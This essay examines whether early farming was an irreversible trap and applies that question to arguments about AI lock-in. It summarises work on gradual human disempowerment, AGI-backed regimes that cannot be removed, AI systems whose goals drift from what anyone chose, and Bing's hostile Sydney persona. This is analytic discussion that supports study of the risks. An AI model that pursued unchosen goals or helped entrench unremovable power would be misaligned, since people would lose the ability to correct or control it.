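*μ*/(*μ* + *H*)

*H* is 1.0 when everyone forages and 1.4 when everyone farms. When the regrowth rate *μ* is 1, wild plants cover 50% of the land among foragers but only about 42% among farmers. The same regrowth rate therefore leaves less wild food once people have taken up farming.

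Suppose everyone forages and wild plant regrowth, *μ*, slowly falls. Wild food becomes scarcer and takes longer to find, but everyone keeps foraging until *μ* reaches a lower threshold, where farming becomes the better option and everyone switches to it. Because farmers remove more wild plants, restoring *μ* to its old value does not restore the old supply of wild food, and people keep farming. If the switch came at *μ* = 1, *μ* would have to rise to 1.4 before wild plants covered half the land again. Everyone returns to foraging once *μ* passes a higher threshold, which also depends on the other costs but lies above the point at which farming began.

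Between the two thresholds, a society can remain in either state, depending on its history. Of two valleys with identical wild plants, one could be farmed and the other foraged only because the first had been through a century of scarce wild food. The paper's summary calls farming "effectively irreversible once established", but the equations support a weaker claim, since enough wild food brings foraging back. Nobody knows whether enough wild food would also return the learning agents to foraging, because Hamon and colleagues report only what happened when wild food returned to its earlier level.

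The equations also allow only two lasting outcomes, in which either everyone farms or nobody does. Societies in eastern North America and Amazonia combined farming with foraging for thousands of years, so an all-or-nothing switch poorly describes how they lived. It may fit better where harvesting a crop took so much work that people had little time for anything else.

Hamon and colleagues list several other things they left out. Their agents cannot store food, which would probably strengthen the lock-in by making farming safer. Their crops do not change genetically, so they never become more productive or come to depend on people. The model also leaves out emigration, which would ease a return to foraging, and rival groups, which could take over the land needed for it. They did let the number of agents grow in a separate experiment. Groups of more than about five usually failed to farm, because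 some agents ate the crop without helping to grow it. Farming spread only when successful agents could produce copies of themselves, up to a limit of 32.

Other models differ on whether people could return to foraging, partly because their assumptions differ. In *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture*, Lemmen (2011) describes a simulation in which a growing population puts pressure on land and game while inventing better ways of getting food. Technology never declines in this model, so a population under pressure always moves further from simple foraging.

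*The growth of human settlements during the Neolithic, clustering and food crisis* (Fedotov, Moss and Campos, 2008) models people along a river valley who can switch back and forth between settled farming and a more mobile, foraging life. How many switch depends on the harvest and the state of the soil. In the model, farmers gather into clusters that look like lasting settlements, but they wear out the land, and the clusters eventually disappear.

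Farming can also make a society less stable even when it supplies only a little of the food. *Toward a theory of non-linear transitions from foraging to farming* (2015) models people who grow some food to reduce the work of feeding themselves. In the model, this saves effort over a few years, but over decades it makes the whole system vulnerable to sudden change when a rare event occurs. People could therefore have good reasons to plant each year and still end up in a situation none of them chose.

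## Do reversals refute the trap, or only its speed?

Early cultivators sometimes went back to foraging, and some societies grew crops for thousands of years without depending on them. Scheidel accepts both points but still thinks farming was a trap. "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap," he writes. In his view, population growth helped close it by making other ways of life less feasible, and random environmental shocks could have done the same. Full-time farmers also had buildings, heavy equipment and stores of seed grain, which exposed them to organised raiding.

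Critics of *The Dawn of Everything* often cite Scheidel's review. In *after the last david graeber*, DeLong (2025) approvingly quotes the historian Bret Devereaux, who called the review "devastating". Other readers found the book's evidence on farming persuasive. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) thought that Graeber and Wengrow "make a good case" against Harari's picture of farming as a kind of parasite. Scheidel disputes few of their facts about early farming, so the disagreement is mostly about what follows from those facts.

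Morris also accepts most of the facts but denies that they contradict evolutionary accounts of history, in which something like natural selection acts on societies. He points out that evolution has no goal and sometimes favours simpler arrangements over more complex ones. He complains that Graeber and Wengrow never say how many exceptions would refute a trend. Defenders of the slow trap should likewise say what would refute their view. If farming can take any length of time to trap people, and any number of them can leave in the meantime, it is hard to see what early evidence could count against it.

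Graeber and Wengrow anticipated the objection, calling it "reasonable" and conceding that the long-term effects of farming matter. They warn against jumping from the beginning of the story to its end, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the first farmers must have been stuck because later ones were. But it doesn't answer Scheidel, who accepts their account of what happened in between and still points to the eventual outcome.

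### A trap that most people leave

Reversals can be frequent even when farming is a trap. Suppose, as an invented example, that each community lives by foraging, light cultivation or committed farming. In any century, a foraging community has a 0.10 chance of taking up light cultivation. A community of light cultivators has a 0.08 chance of going back to foraging and a 0.02 chance of committing to farming. A community that commits to farming never leaves it.

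When light cultivators change their way of life, they go back to foraging four times out of five. The average number of reversions before a community commits is therefore 0.8/0.2, or four. Each spell of foraging or light cultivation lasts 1/0.10 = 10 centuries on average. With four reversions, a community goes through five spells of each, so the average time to commitment is

5 × (10 + 10) = 100 centuries, or 10,000 years

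About one community in five commits to farming without ever returning to foraging, and about one in ten returns at least ten times. The share of communities committed to farming is 23% after 3,000 years, 63% after 10,000 and 96% after 30,000. A perfect archaeological record of this world would contain about four returns to foraging for every commitment, even though every community eventually commits.

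The process could be faster without changing the average number of reversals. If all three chances were three times as large, communities would take about 3,300 years to commit and would still revert four times on average.

Scheidel goes too far, however, when he calls the idea that planting a single seed was a point of no return "in the end, true". In the example, a community that has just begun to plant takes another 9,000 years on average to commit, compared with 10,000 for one that has never planted. The first seed makes little difference, and most communities that plant it go back to foraging before they reach the point of no return, which is when they commit.

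The example contains a trap because one of its rules forbids committed farmers to leave. We can't learn from it whether real farmers lived under such a rule.

### What if committed farmers can leave?

Now suppose that committed farmers have a small chance, *e*, of going back to light cultivation in any century. In the long run, the share of communities in each way of life settles down, because as many enter it as leave it. If *F*, *L* and *C* are the shares of foragers, light cultivators and committed farmers, then

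0.10*F* = 0.08*L* and 0.02*L* = *eC*

Since the three shares add up to 1, the long-run share of committed farmers is

*C* = 1/(1 + 90*e*)

| Chance of leaving per century, *e* | Average stay in committed farming | Long-run share of committed farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 years | 99% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 years | 92% |
| 0.005 | 20,000 years | 69% |
| 0.02 | 5,000 years | 36% |

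If *e* is above zero, every community eventually leaves committed farming, and the trap becomes a balance between communities entering and leaving it. That balance can still heavily favor farming. When *e* is 0.001, a community that committed 10,000 years ago has a 90% chance of never having left, which would hardly differ from a trap for the people living there.

We can learn little about *e* from the early centuries. After 3,000 years, 23% of communities are committed farmers if nobody can leave, and 18% if *e* is 0.02. Archaeologists could not detect that difference with the evidence they have. After 10,000 years the figures are 63% and 34%, a much clearer difference. Graeber and Wengrow's best evidence comes from the early period, when a permanent trap and one that communities could leave fairly easily would look much alike.

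Most of that evidence also comes from gardeners who were living mainly on wild food when they dropped their gardens. It helps us estimate the 0.08 chance that light cultivators go back, but not *e*, which we can estimate only from people who had depended on their crops. The Cheyenne and the ancestors of the Moriori show that *e* was above zero for small groups with good alternatives. Nobody has a reliable figure for crowded villages. To refute the slow trap, archaeologists would need to find committed farmers going back to wild food, without mass death or conquest, about as often as others took up committed farming.

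The chance of leaving probably also fell over time, as growing populations and neighbouring farms made it harder to return to foraging. Suppose this chance, *e*, is 0.02 while farming villages are scattered and drops to 0.0001 once they fill the land. The long-run share of committed farmers then rises from 36% to 99%, even if people want to leave just as much as before. Early reversals are therefore a poor guide to how easily later farmers could have left.

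The astrophysicist Tom Murphy, who reviewed the book as a self-described amateur, makes a similar point with a river. People can get in and out easily near the source, where the flow is gentle, but not in the rapids further down. He prefers to call farming a "deep attractor", a state that draws most societies in over time, rather than a mousetrap that snapped shut. He also criticises Graeber and Wengrow for studying each society in isolation, without asking what happens when societies come into contact. This criticism seems fair, because a village's freedom to stop farming depended partly on what its neighbours did, and the book says little about that.

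### Does conquest change the argument?

Wengrow defended the book, mainly on the subject of states, in an exchange published as *Material conditions and human freedom* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024). The historian Annelien de Dijn had pointed out that most people now live under bureaucratic states, and that the book does not conclusively explain how they lost the freedom to live otherwise. Wengrow answered that there is no particular reason to see today's nation-states as the logical result of processes that began in the distant past. States spread, he wrote, more often through "armed conquest, colonialism, and empire". He also called it "myth-making" to treat the periods when people moved away from organised power as mere "lag-times" in the rise of the state.

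Part of this reply applies to farming too. California and Australia are farmed today because Europeans conquered them, so their fields are not evidence that the foragers who lived there were slowly becoming farmers. Treating the modern map as the natural end of a process that began with the first crops ignores this violence.

But conquest doesn't make farming any easier to leave. Diamond's version of the trap relies on conquest, since farmers kill their foraging neighbours or drive them off. A village that wants to forage again needs land, and it faces the same shortage whether other farmers took that land by force or filled it gradually. Wengrow's point weakens the claim that farming had to spread, but not the claim that people could rarely go back once it had.

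Wengrow and his critics also mean different things by evolution, so they can agree about who conquered whom and still disagree about whether to call it evolution. Wengrow says that the spread of states was not evolutionary, provided one rejects defining evolution as "survival of the fittest". Richerson and colleagues count driving out the neighbours as one of the ways their competitive ratchet works.

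In an earlier exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Wengrow wrote that conventional histories are a myth that leaves people pessimistic about changing their societies. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose review had prompted the letter, valued the book's case against the idea that "what happened had to have happened", but cautioned that "possibilities may not be probabilities". In the worked example in which communities cannot leave committed farming, any community could avoid committing for 30,000 years, but only about 4% would.

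### Which version survives?

The evidence refutes the version of the trap in which a single step commits people to farming. Societies in eastern North America grew crops for some 4,000 years while eating a lot of wild food, and some Fremont people seem to have moved between full-time farming and full-time foraging. Harari's chain of small improvements, each leading to the next, may describe some villages, but it fails as a general account of what happened to people who began to plant.

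The strict claim that no community could leave farming once it depended on its crops is also false, because the Cheyenne did. Their case does not refute the weaker claim that a large, crowded farming community could seldom return to wild food without losing most of its people or sending them elsewhere. That claim rests mainly on calculations of how many people wild food can support, and archaeologists have not observed a series of villages trying to leave farming and failing.

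Whole regions could lose most of their farming for centuries, as Utah did with maize and much of Britain probably did with cereals. Crops eventually returned to both, but newcomers had a large part in bringing them back. A region's return to farming is therefore weak evidence that the people who had given it up were drawn back to it.

For the world as a whole, the trap narrative holds as an account of a long drift that became very hard to undo. Murphy puts the human population 10,000 years ago at roughly 10 million. More than 8 billion people are alive now, at least 800 times as many. Even if the world still had as much wild food as it did then, that food would feed about one person in 800.

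Very large retreats from farming have happened since it became widespread. Scheidel repeats Graeber and Wengrow's figure of some 50 million hectares of farmland in Central and South America, an area about the size of Spain, that went back to wilderness after European conquest and disease. But this land was abandoned because of mass death, so its abandonment is not evidence that the farmers were free to give up farming.

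### Was the outcome inevitable?

Farming could have been very hard to leave even if it was not bound to take over the world. Graeber and Wengrow focus on inevitability near the end of their discussion of states, where they imagine an opponent saying that "the inevitable took a little longer to happen". Scheidel replies that inevitability is a much stricter standard than a strong trend, and that few claims about history could meet it. He is right that his argument doesn't need to. The two sides are therefore partly arguing past each other, since Scheidel could be right about the trap even if history might have gone differently, as Graeber and Wengrow argue.

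The question is hard to settle because world history ran only once. Murphy describes it as a "single—seemingly conclusive—global experimental run" and, in *Babylonian Banter*, dismisses most speculation about alternatives as worthless. But if we refuse to consider alternatives, we cannot say how likely the actual outcome was. Today's farmed world is consistent with farming having had a 99% chance of taking over, or only a 30% chance.

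The separate origins of farming help a little, because they look like repeated trials. Suppose, generously, that farming started independently in 11 places and lasted in all of them. If a start has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that all *n* starts survive is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of *q* that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

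For 11 starts, this is about 24%. So even a perfect record would leave room for nearly one start in four to fail.

The starts were not fully independent either. Murphy points out that they came soon after the climate settled at the beginning of the Holocene, and doubts that this was a coincidence. A shared cause suggests that farming was likely to begin once the climate allowed it, but it also means that the 11 starts amount to fewer than 11 independent trials. If they amounted to only three, the limit on *q* would rise to 63%. The list is also biased toward success, because a start that died out early may have left no domesticated plants for archaeologists to recognise.

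Even a whole region is too small a test case if interaction between societies matters. Farmers in Syria and Egypt could affect one another, but neither group could affect farmers in Mexico. Graeber and Wengrow therefore treat the Americas before 1492 as "the one truly independent point of comparison" with the Old World. They ask whether cereal farming is a trap and whether monarchy was inevitable, and North American history leads them to answer "a resounding 'no'". Their main evidence is Cahokia, the maize-growing city on the Mississippi that was abandoned in the fourteenth century. In their account, its people left to escape violent rulers, and later societies designed their politics to keep such rulers from returning.

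Scheidel thinks Cahokia is too little evidence for this conclusion. North America was thinly populated, which made it easier for people to leave, and its would-be rulers had no horses to help them extend their power. In Central America and the Andes, some 7,000 years passed between the first known crops and the first states, so the lack of lasting states further north by 1492 was not unusual. Morris adds that societies usually rebuild within a few centuries of a collapse if outsiders leave them alone. He suspects North Americans would have done so by the nineteenth or twentieth century, but the European conquest makes this impossible to check.

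Cahokia is even weaker evidence about farming. People could abandon a city and its rulers without abandoning maize, and many peoples of eastern North America, including the Wendat and the Haudenosaunee, were growing it when Europeans arrived. In Mexico and Peru, large populations had come to depend on crops without contact with Old World farmers. The Americas therefore seem to support the view that committed farming was likely to become widespread somewhere, given a few thousand years of suitable climate. But two cases are few, and a third, Australia, doesn't fit this view well, though a defender of the slow trap could say that people there needed more time. In the worked example, 37% of communities are still uncommitted after 10,000 years.

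Farming began independently in New Guinea but had a different outcome there. In *Foragers and farmers*, the writer and small-scale farmer Chris Smaje notes that people there probably domesticated sugarcane about 10,000 years ago. Their descendants continued to forage, garden and raise livestock, and never built expansionist states. More than 9,000 years later, Europeans grew the same plant with slave labour in the Caribbean. Smaje concludes that farming was necessary but not sufficient for the modern world, and that political relationships mattered more than the crop. This is a good argument against the idea that the first gardens led inevitably to empires, but it doesn't show that people could easily give up farming, since New Guineans kept their gardens.

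De Dijn suggests that industrial weapons and technology may have made the victory of states inevitable only in the past few centuries. Before the industrial revolution, she points out, peoples without bureaucratic states could still defeat those who had them, as Genghis Khan's Mongols did in China. The Mongol victories show that the triumph of the bureaucratic state was not settled in the thirteenth century. But the Mongols were herders who depended on domesticated animals, so their victories don't show whether a world of foragers was still possible by then.

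## What do arguments about AI lock-in claim?

A claim that society could become locked into AI needs a definition of "irreversible". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) call a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Such a change has lasting effects, would be impossible or extremely hard to reverse, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no substitute. Getting rid of electricity, for example, would probably kill huge numbers of people, because healthcare and trade rely on it. If people dismantled all nuclear weapons, they would still know how to build them, so great powers would still have to take them into account in any war.

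This definition treats very costly changes as impossible, and it leaves out a ruler who could easily change course but never will. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, covers that case by defining a feature of the long-term future as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) A state that could give up its AI systems but almost certainly never will is locked in only under the second definition.

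### Lock-in to a technology

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur explained how a technology can win a market for reasons that have little to do with its quality. His model, described in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, relies on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. A railway, for example, benefits more from a track gauge that connecting railways also use. Small chance events give one technology an early lead, and increasing returns magnify that lead.

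Suppose buyers arrive in random order and choose between techniques A and B. Half prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, but each existing user of a technique adds 1 point to its value. Once A is 11 users ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. On average, one technique gets that far ahead after 121 purchases, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be.

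Economists disagree about how often this leaves people with a bad technology. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguish three forms of path dependence. In the mildest, early choices affect later ones but do no harm. In the second, people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew but is costly to change. In the third, people failed to take a better option that was within reach. Only the third is a mistake that a market could have corrected. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets had locked in inferior outcomes, but added that economists know less about what happens outside markets.

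This criticism applies only weakly to arguments about AI, because many of them concern governments and beliefs. Those arguments also need only the second form of path dependence, since a society could regret relying on AI even if every step had been reasonable. But the criticism is a good reason to ask whether people really cannot switch. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and that a single standard replaced them after the Union won the Civil War. Users of each gauge had good reasons to keep it until a larger network made switching worthwhile.

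### Relying on AI

In the dependence argument, firms and governments hand work to AI because it is cheaper or faster. The people who used to do the work leave or get out of practice, and fewer newcomers learn it. After some years, switching off the AI would stop the work, so no organisation could do it without serious harm to itself, especially if its rivals kept theirs.

Some evidence supports the middle of this argument. *AI Debris* (2026) draws on older research on automation to argue that removing an AI system does not restore the human skill it displaced. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who no longer do routine tasks are badly prepared to step in when a machine fails. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that firms may maintain output while losing the capacity to recover, which would make the loss hard to notice until something broke.

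*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skills drop abruptly once AI performs well enough, and return far more slowly than they disappeared. In this model, a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. The proposed remedy is for people to do 20% of their tasks without AI, which in one reported case preserves 92% more skill than the baseline. That increase is relative, so if only 10% of the original skill would otherwise survive, the remedy would raise it to about 19%.

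The weakest premise is that rebuilding lost skills would be too difficult or expensive. Recovery takes centuries in the model because it assumes that skills spread again very slowly, and the paper lists slow recovery as a prediction for others to test. An organisation that chose to stop using AI could keep it running while training staff, and could even use it to teach them, but it could do neither if the AI failed without warning. The argument is therefore more convincing about sudden failure than about planned withdrawal. Competition makes planned withdrawal harder, although a law that applied to every firm in a country would remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors.

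People can also depend on AI without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their means of changing course even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. Firms have to attract workers and customers, and governments have to keep the support of taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

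If AI did most of this work, people would have less to bargain with, and institutions would have less reason to look after them. Firms and states that kept people in charge would tend to lose to those that did not. Some of the change could come early, as people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible", because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

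Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not rescue the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. People might still be rich in such a world and lose only their say in how it is run. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

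The weakest premise is that people lose control of an institution once it stops needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that institutions that still need everyone else's work protect pensioners, but this means nobody has observed the situation they fear. Studies of individual users don't supply that evidence either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in people's actual conversations with AI, but describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more structural and permanent. The 2026 paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI, so some people would remain necessary for a while.

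Jedlička's broader objection is that in such scenarios all the feedback makes things worse and nobody effectively fights back. He expects conflict, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, or when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, some of which might reverse.

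Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They think states could use AI to predict and shut down unrest, and that an automated army and police force would have no officers who might refuse orders. Jedlička argues convincingly that the change would not be smooth, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and also foresees a powerful bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI. Timing seems to matter most, because workers and voters who object while governments still need them have far more leverage than they would later.

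### Rulers who never lose power

A third argument is that people who gain power could use AI to keep it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gave examples of rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution built on AGI could protect itself from foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion, all of which have destabilised governments in the past.

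An institution that wanted to lock in its goals would first need to preserve them exactly. Digital storage makes this fairly easy. If one bit of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, keeping three independent copies and using the value most of them share cuts the risk to about 3 in a million. The institution would then need AI systems that faithfully pursued those goals. It could test them, reset them often, or start up an untouched copy of the original system and ask it to judge hard cases. Finally, it would need enough economic and military power to stop anyone from interfering. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution is feasible and could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, but they mostly leave open how likely it is.

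In *Weak point in most important century*, Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier, shorter version of the argument "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the longer version still has a gap. They are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful to their goals than that those goals could be stored or interference prevented. An AI system has to keep learning to cope with a changing world, and what it learns may change its values. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system the intended goals in the first place. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people keep building more capable systems without solving this problem, the likely result is rule by AI with goals nobody chose. People would then have lost power permanently, but the AI systems' values might keep changing.

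In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that leaders could start with temporary control and keep extending it, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

Whether a regime can last forever this way depends on how its risk of losing power changes from term to term. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each term, the first term lasts about ten years, and each later term is twice as long as the last. After ten terms, or about 10,000 years, only 35% of such regimes would remain, and eventually all of them would fall. If the risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved with every term, 81% would last forever. To have a chance of lasting forever, rulers would therefore have to keep reducing their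 risk of losing power in each term, even as the terms grew longer.

The usual objection to lock-in is that history has always been in flux, so the future will be too. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison supports lock-in only if AI would remove the causes of change, as friction slows the ball. Natural death has always forced rulers to hand over power, and MacAskill puts some weight on the prospect of it ending. The evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, but the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. If Sandberg is right, preventing coups and invasions would do much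 more than immortality to keep a dictator in power. MacAskill's more recent work for Forethought includes a January 2026 paper with Rose Hadshar, *AGI and World Government*.

### Learning from people who learned from models

Beliefs could become locked in without anyone seeking power. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write. People pick up ideas from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

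Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a noisy measurement. The AI combines people's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the result already includes their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence again each round.

Let *λ*₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Confidence that goes once around the loop comes back multiplied by

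(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

Everyone converges on the truth if this number is below 1, because the echoes fade. Above 1, the echoes grow, and new measurements cannot correct the early errors. With 100 people, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

A chatbot's millions of users would make lock-in more likely if the weights stayed fixed, but the weights may change as the population grows. A developer might treat all users together as a single source, which would make *λ*₁ equal to 1/(*N* − 1). The expression then reduces to *λ*₂, and beliefs lock in only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, but do not measure these weights in real use.

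They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people started with views from Reddit debates on four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the authority summed up everyone's views and the people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the simulated people received no new evidence, and a hundred copies of one model may come to agree more easily than a hundred real people.

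Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

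If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend did turn downward at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could examine. They then looked at the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

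The drop in topic diversity when the chatbot's version changed is weak evidence of lock-in. People who raise a narrower range of topics with a chatbot do not necessarily agree with one another, let alone agree on something false. They may have learned what each version was good for. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why diversity dropped, and they call for randomised trials.

According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), nobody has yet studied the complete loop, in which people's more uniform work becomes the training data for the systems that made it uniform. Other papers cover parts of it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that scientists explored as a group. *How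 LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-generated peer reviews are already changing the criteria for judging all papers, including those that people wrote without AI. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. Lock-in may then be harder to escape than when it affects only individuals.

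Some findings suggest otherwise. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups revised stories. All-AI groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. This is a reason to doubt simulations in which AI plays every role.

Developers can also break a loop they notice. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave the same way. Companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent this. A false belief that most users shared would be much harder to spot, because it wouldn't look like a malfunction.

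### Which step has to be irreversible?

Only the dependence argument requires adoption itself to become irreversible. It would fail if firms and governments could stop using AI whenever they wanted to without unacceptable losses. The argument still works if early users can stop, because the difficulty begins when people have lost the skills to do without AI.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if countries adopted and abandoned AI several times along the way, provided that people later lost the ability to correct their institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly requires that people lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The argument about lasting control depends even less on whether ordinary adoption lasts, because a government with a loyal AI army might be impossible to remove even if most firms and households stopped using AI.

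In Qiu and colleagues' model, beliefs stay locked in only as long as people keep trusting the AI, although the argument about beliefs also seems to concern a later stage. Each person in the model has a private estimate, based only on their own measurements, which keeps improving. If people began to ignore the AI (*λ*₂ = 0), they would immediately return to that estimate. Real people rarely keep a separate estimate like this, so they might hold on to a false belief long after they stopped using the chatbot they learned it from.

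A lock-in can pass the point of no return well before it takes effect. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach this point, or "lock-in escape velocity", even though no one yet has the technology for permanent control. If so, people could pass it while most uses of AI were still easy to give up.

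## Does the farming record weaken the case for AI lock-in?

Writers on AI often compare it with the beginnings of farming, but few do so to ask whether people could go back. Many use farming as a measure of how large a change AI could bring, though a change that large could still be reversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, who called AI "transformative" if it led to a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that these revolutions would be the closest historical parallels if AI replaced human labour in most fields.

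Optimists use the comparison with farming to argue that AI will benefit people. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) presents AI as the third in a series of liberations: farming freed people from food scarcity, machines freed them from much heavy labour, and AI is now freeing them from routine mental work. The skeletons from Dickson Mounds are hard to reconcile with the claim about farming, since the farmers there were worse nourished than the foragers before them.

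Others see farming as a warning about who benefits from new technology. According to *Economists Being Economists*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson begin *Power and Progress* with contented foragers who fall into organised farming. A summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative adds that nobles in medieval Europe captured the wealth from better farming and built cathedrals with it, while peasants stayed close to starvation. But Acemoglu and Johnson think people can steer technology toward shared prosperity, so they aren't describing a trap. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, also thinks farming probably made people less healthy and happy. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says Ball expects some form of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within 20 years.

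Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes the comparison closest to the trap narrative. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and farming is his main historical example. His account of how farmers displaced foragers is close to Diamond's, but he rejects Diamond's word "mistake" because nobody made the choice. Wan's (2026) blog post *What wheat, smartphones, and AI have in common* retells Harari's wheat story as a parallel to today's technology.

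In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) apply the comparison to everyday work. They liken people who search the web to foragers, who go from site to site picking up facts, and chatbot users to farmers, who plant prompts, weed out errors and save good prompts to plant again. They expect farming to become the main way people get information, but they call the two methods complementary. People already paste search results into chatbots and ask chatbots for search terms. The risks they list include lost skills, reliance on too few systems, and a kind of sharecropping in which the owners of AI platforms take most of the gains.

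### Harari from wheat to AI

Harari's current warning about AI is quite unlike his story about wheat, in which people trapped themselves by small steps while the wheat simply grew. In an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari*, he described AI as an agent, not a tool. He said a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an AI-run armed drone could decide which building to hit, and AI could invent a weapon nobody had thought of. In the same interview he was cautious about whether life had got worse since the Stone Age, saying only that foragers "were not much more miserable than us."

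According to IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари*, a Russian-language report from October 2026, Harari has also compared people under AI to livestock. A cow knows that people exist, but it doesn't know about the money and markets its life depends on, and nobody could explain them to it. Harari expects AI to take over finance and administration, leaving people in a world they cannot understand.

The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that Harari said in London that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one. His best-known line, that wheat domesticated us, is a counterexample if taken literally, because wheat has no intelligence. If it is only a figure of speech, the wheat story is about people trapping themselves, and it offers little support for his fear of a more intelligent agent.

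Harari does not think the outcome is settled. He said people are still in control, though wrong decisions could end that very quickly. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who hosted the event, summed up his and fellow speaker Maria Ressa's message as "nothing is inevitable".

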